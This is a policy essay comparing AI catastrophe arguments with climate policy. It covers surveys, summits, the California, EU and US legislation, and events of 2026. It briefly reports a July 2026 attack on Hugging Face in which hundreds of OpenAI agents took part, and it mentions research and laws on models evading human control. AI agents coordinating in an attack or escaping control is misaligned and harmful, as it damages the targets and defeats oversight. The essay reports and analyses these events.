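A separate tracker, Americans On AI, surveys a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling, which is more reliable than letting people volunteer. In its first results, 77% of Americans thought AI was already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, or was likely to, and 71% thought it was already helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or was likely to.

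But people can believe a danger is likely without making it a priority. Seismic's respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. When another survey asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, without suggesting answers, 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests many don't yet vote on it.

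Britain may be similar. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, claims to have found language about AI that appeals to both Reform and Green voters. Diffusion is promoting its own message research, so the claim deserves some caution.

American opinion on AI now looks rather like opinion on climate change in the late 1990s, before the two parties' supporters moved apart. Engagious found hints of how the same split could happen with AI. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as an off switch and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents, but disliked the idea of "more regulation" and distrusted the officials who would enforce it. Some conservative men also worried that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

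In climate experiments, people judged the same policy differently when they thought the other party had proposed it. In the AI Policy Institute's questions about the off switch and safety standards, people compared policies rather than parties, so the results can't show how much of the agreement would remain if a president campaigned against those policies.

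## Where have catastrophe arguments about AI moved governments?

Governments began to talk about catastrophe from AI in 2023, before most voters had thought much about it. Some of the people who warned them argued that even a small chance of catastrophe justified action, while others claimed that catastrophe was likely.

### A small chance or the likely outcome?

Daniel Raimi, who studies energy policy at the think tank Resources for the Future, wrote in its magazine, Resources, that he doesn't know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but thinks policymakers should build guardrails "even if there's a small chance" of one. He cites Weitzman's work on fat tails as the precedent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) made a similar argument, using the example of cities that put up earthquake-safe buildings even though an earthquake is unlikely.

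Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we should expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path when he endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

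These arguments support different policies because the value of protection depends on how likely catastrophe is. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 for each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of output a year. For a one-in-1,000 chance, the figure is $10,000 per person, and for one in a million it is $10. These figures assume that the money removes the whole risk. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, they fall by 90%.

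Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 1,000 can justify safety tests and audits, but may reject a permanent ban because it would also give up AI's benefits. The ban is easy to justify if the chance is 50%.

Jones's calculation doesn't depend on infinite losses or on concern for people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports doing more to prevent catastrophe, without relying on longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. They think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Weitzman's infinite result would have justified much the same sacrifices.

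Discounting future losses matters less for AI than for the climate. Raimi notes that some experts expect AI catastrophes within several years, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away. Even at a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss ten years from now counts about three-quarters as much as the same loss today.

Critics say that advocates use tiny probabilities to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a term Yudkowsky himself coined in 2007. In the story behind the name, a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that paying seems worthwhile even if he is almost certainly lying. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, wants Congress to block state laws that rest on the idea that "the smallest possibility of existential disaster" justifies extreme precaution.

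The objection about small probabilities doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't think the probability of catastrophe is small. Nor does it apply to anyone who accepts the median estimate of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although that estimate is an opinion, not a measurement. The objection is more damaging to advocates who give no number, because their listeners can't tell whether "a small chance" means one in 20 or one in a billion.

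Saying that catastrophe is likely avoids the charge but requires more proof. Suppose the argument has five steps and a listener gives each an 80% chance of being right. The conclusion then has a 33% chance of being right, which is still terrifying, but a listener promised near-certainty may feel that the argument has failed. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky argued that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the same year, finds his premises plausible but calls the article "lousy communication" because he never explained his reasoning to readers.

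### Official language

Supporters of either argument could sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and gave no probability of extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

Six days before the statement, after meeting the same three executives, the British government had already listed "existential threats" among the risks of AI. The statement therefore didn't introduce the idea to the government, though its signatories may have done so in person. Its influence on the European Commission is easier to establish. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

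In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held a summit on AI at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development.

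Governments renamed the "AI Safety Summit" the "AI Action Summit" when they met in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement dealt mostly with access, innovation and sustainability, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Sunak's summit as a sign of how much policy interest existential risk has attracted, and argues that the case for the risk should be correspondingly strong. It disputes recent versions of the claim that advanced AI would seek power. But by then, much of the government response consisted of declarations and research, which a fairly weak case can justify, whereas a ban would need a much stronger one.

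### An IPCC for AI?

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that oversight could start with a body like the IPCC, according to a Guardian article cited in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. At the summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts work on it, with advice from a panel that some 30 countries nominated. Governments don't approve its summary line by line as they do with the IPCC's, so they can't weaken the wording but also haven't committed themselves to it.

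The International AI Safety Report faces the same difficulty that IPCC reports had with very high climate sensitivity. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, says that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. Socolow had urged the IPCC to report its authors' disagreements in this way, though he also wanted the probabilities.

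No finance ministry has a calculation that could use these findings, whereas American officials could give climate sensitivity a probability distribution with a longer tail and see how the social cost of carbon changed. For AI, the change in official analysis has been in testing. Britain set up an institute in 2023 to check advanced models for dangerous abilities, including any that might help them escape human control, and the United States soon created its own. Governments very likely would not have done this so early without warnings of catastrophe.

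Research on loss of control has not produced a probability either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible. It still argues that regulators can't rely on probabilities alone and must consider "asymmetric downside risk", which is the tail argument. The precautions it recommends, monitoring and further research, are modest.

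### Catastrophe in law

California offers the best evidence of influence on decisions, because its legislature passed two versions of the same idea. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the first, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

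The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act and two bills in Congress. One bill is by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The other, which Scholz endorsed, is by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

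| Measure | Computing operations used in training | Harm | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, hire auditors | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Law |
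| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | "Systemic risk" | Assess and reduce the risk, report incidents | Law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Over 10^26 | Loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and others | Government tests before release | Proposed |
| Sanders–Casar | At least 10^25 | Destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | Proposed |

SB 53 covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade human control. A state law probably wouldn't cover evading human control if nobody had warned of extinction. But the law's threshold of 50 deaths is the scale of a plane crash, so a legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction could still vote for the bill. Frazier's complaint doesn't apply to this law, because it is limited to "foreseeable and material" risks and mainly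 requires companies to publish their plans.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois's law includes the audits that California had dropped.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared, partly because they feared catastrophe and partly because they worried about copyright and the power of American companies. A 2025 code of practice for these models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks.

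Like 2°C, the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations give everyone something definite to plan around, although a model doesn't become dangerous at either number. Developers also set their own capability thresholds, which are closer to the actual danger. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic was applying the tail argument by acting on a danger it hadn't confirmed. SB 53 requires large developers to keep such commitments, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

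### Did the incidents of 2026 do more?

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had already named loss of control as a danger in 2025, but the attack drew many more members of Congress to the issue. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write guidelines for controlling agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

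Interest rose most in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned online that AI could kill everyone within a decade. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman says this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". The warning from a credible messenger therefore drew more interest than the attack alone had in two months, though the attack had probably made the warning easier to believe.

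On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump rejected a slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees AI as a contest with China. He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

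About two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In October, a new federal task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

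The accord is the best evidence that the events of 2026 influenced the administration, but a company that misses these deadlines breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House had considered giving the accord legal force, but in November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". His government was prepared to restrict the industry to hold back China, but not to prevent a catastrophe. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* notes that it had just issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to get an American licence before exporting advanced chips.

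In September the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends an agreement Joe Biden and Xi made two years earlier on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

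Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. Public First, which campaigns for stricter AI rules with some funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* also reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, won. Many of those held safe seats, so the success rates are weak evidence of which side voters preferred.

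It is also unclear how much catastrophe arguments mattered to voters. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI drove only 1% of votes. Both can be true, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the main one. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but people who live near a data centre have reasons to object that are unrelated to extinction.

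In mid-November the federal bills were still proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will push for legislation, but calls its scope and timing uncertain while Trump is president. So far the incidents have produced bills, investigations and promises, but no binding federal safety law.

### Lessons from climate policy

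*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, gives reasons to expect this. It notes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to change proportionate to the problem. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. The essay argues that AI policy has had the crisis and the ideas but lacks a broad movement. After the Hugging Face attack, some people replied that it was only a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and attention shifted elsewhere.

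The legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, also look to climate policy for lessons. Jonathan Wiener had earlier described a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect the rarest disasters because they have no experience of them. Governments often tighten rules after an accident, which would be impossible after an extinction. If he is right, governments can learn only from smaller incidents like the July attack.

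*Notes from the other existential risk* also warns against fixating on the date when AI matches human intelligence, as climate campaigners did with 1.5°C. It says campaigners were wrong to treat adaptation as surrender for so long. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness, but by 2008 he had changed his mind. For AI, adaptation means preparing society for dangerous systems that nobody manages to prevent. This preparation becomes more important as the number of developers grows.

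The 2023 essay that criticised Yudkowsky recommended patience, early victories and lasting organisations. It cited the Inflation Reduction Act as an example of what decades of preparation can achieve, but Congress cut back most of that law's clean energy credits in 2025. The essay also assumed that AI's disruptions over the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, which is harder to believe after an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents.

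Raimi's other lessons come from energy projects. He notes that local opposition has blocked or delayed about $156 billion of possible investment in data centres, and advises developers to hire locally and pay their share of taxes. He also proposes a national fund, like those Norway and Alaska built from oil, and help for people who lose their jobs. This is sensible advice for making the industry acceptable, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe. A data centre can still be used to train a dangerous model if its developer hires locally and pays its taxes, and buying off local opposition would remove one of the few things now slowing the industry.

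### Where the comparison fails

Billions of people and firms emit greenhouse gases, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. That should make AI easier to regulate. For example, representatives of all six signatories of the White House accord could meet on one day in December to discuss deadlines. It also means a single company that ignores the rules could do great harm.

Negotiators took 23 years to get from the 1992 climate convention to the Paris Agreement. AI is developing quickly, and some experts claim it could cause a catastrophe within several years. If they are right, a strategy that takes decades to work would be too slow.

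The large benefits that AI companies promise also make restraint harder to argue for. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2023) remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because fossil fuels powered most of the modern economy, and their defenders could point to benefits that people already had. But solar power eventually gave governments a cheap replacement, and the essay suggests that safe AI is unlikely ever to undercut unsafe AI in the same way.

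Weaker scientific agreement may be the most serious difference. Climate scientists can measure warming, and nearly all of them agree on its cause. AI experts have no comparable measure of danger, and some consider losing control of AI implausible while others consider it likely. Many people who build AI acknowledge serious risks, whereas for decades few in the oil industry did. But this hasn't convinced sceptics. When the leaders of AI companies asked for a slowdown, Trump asked in reply when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.
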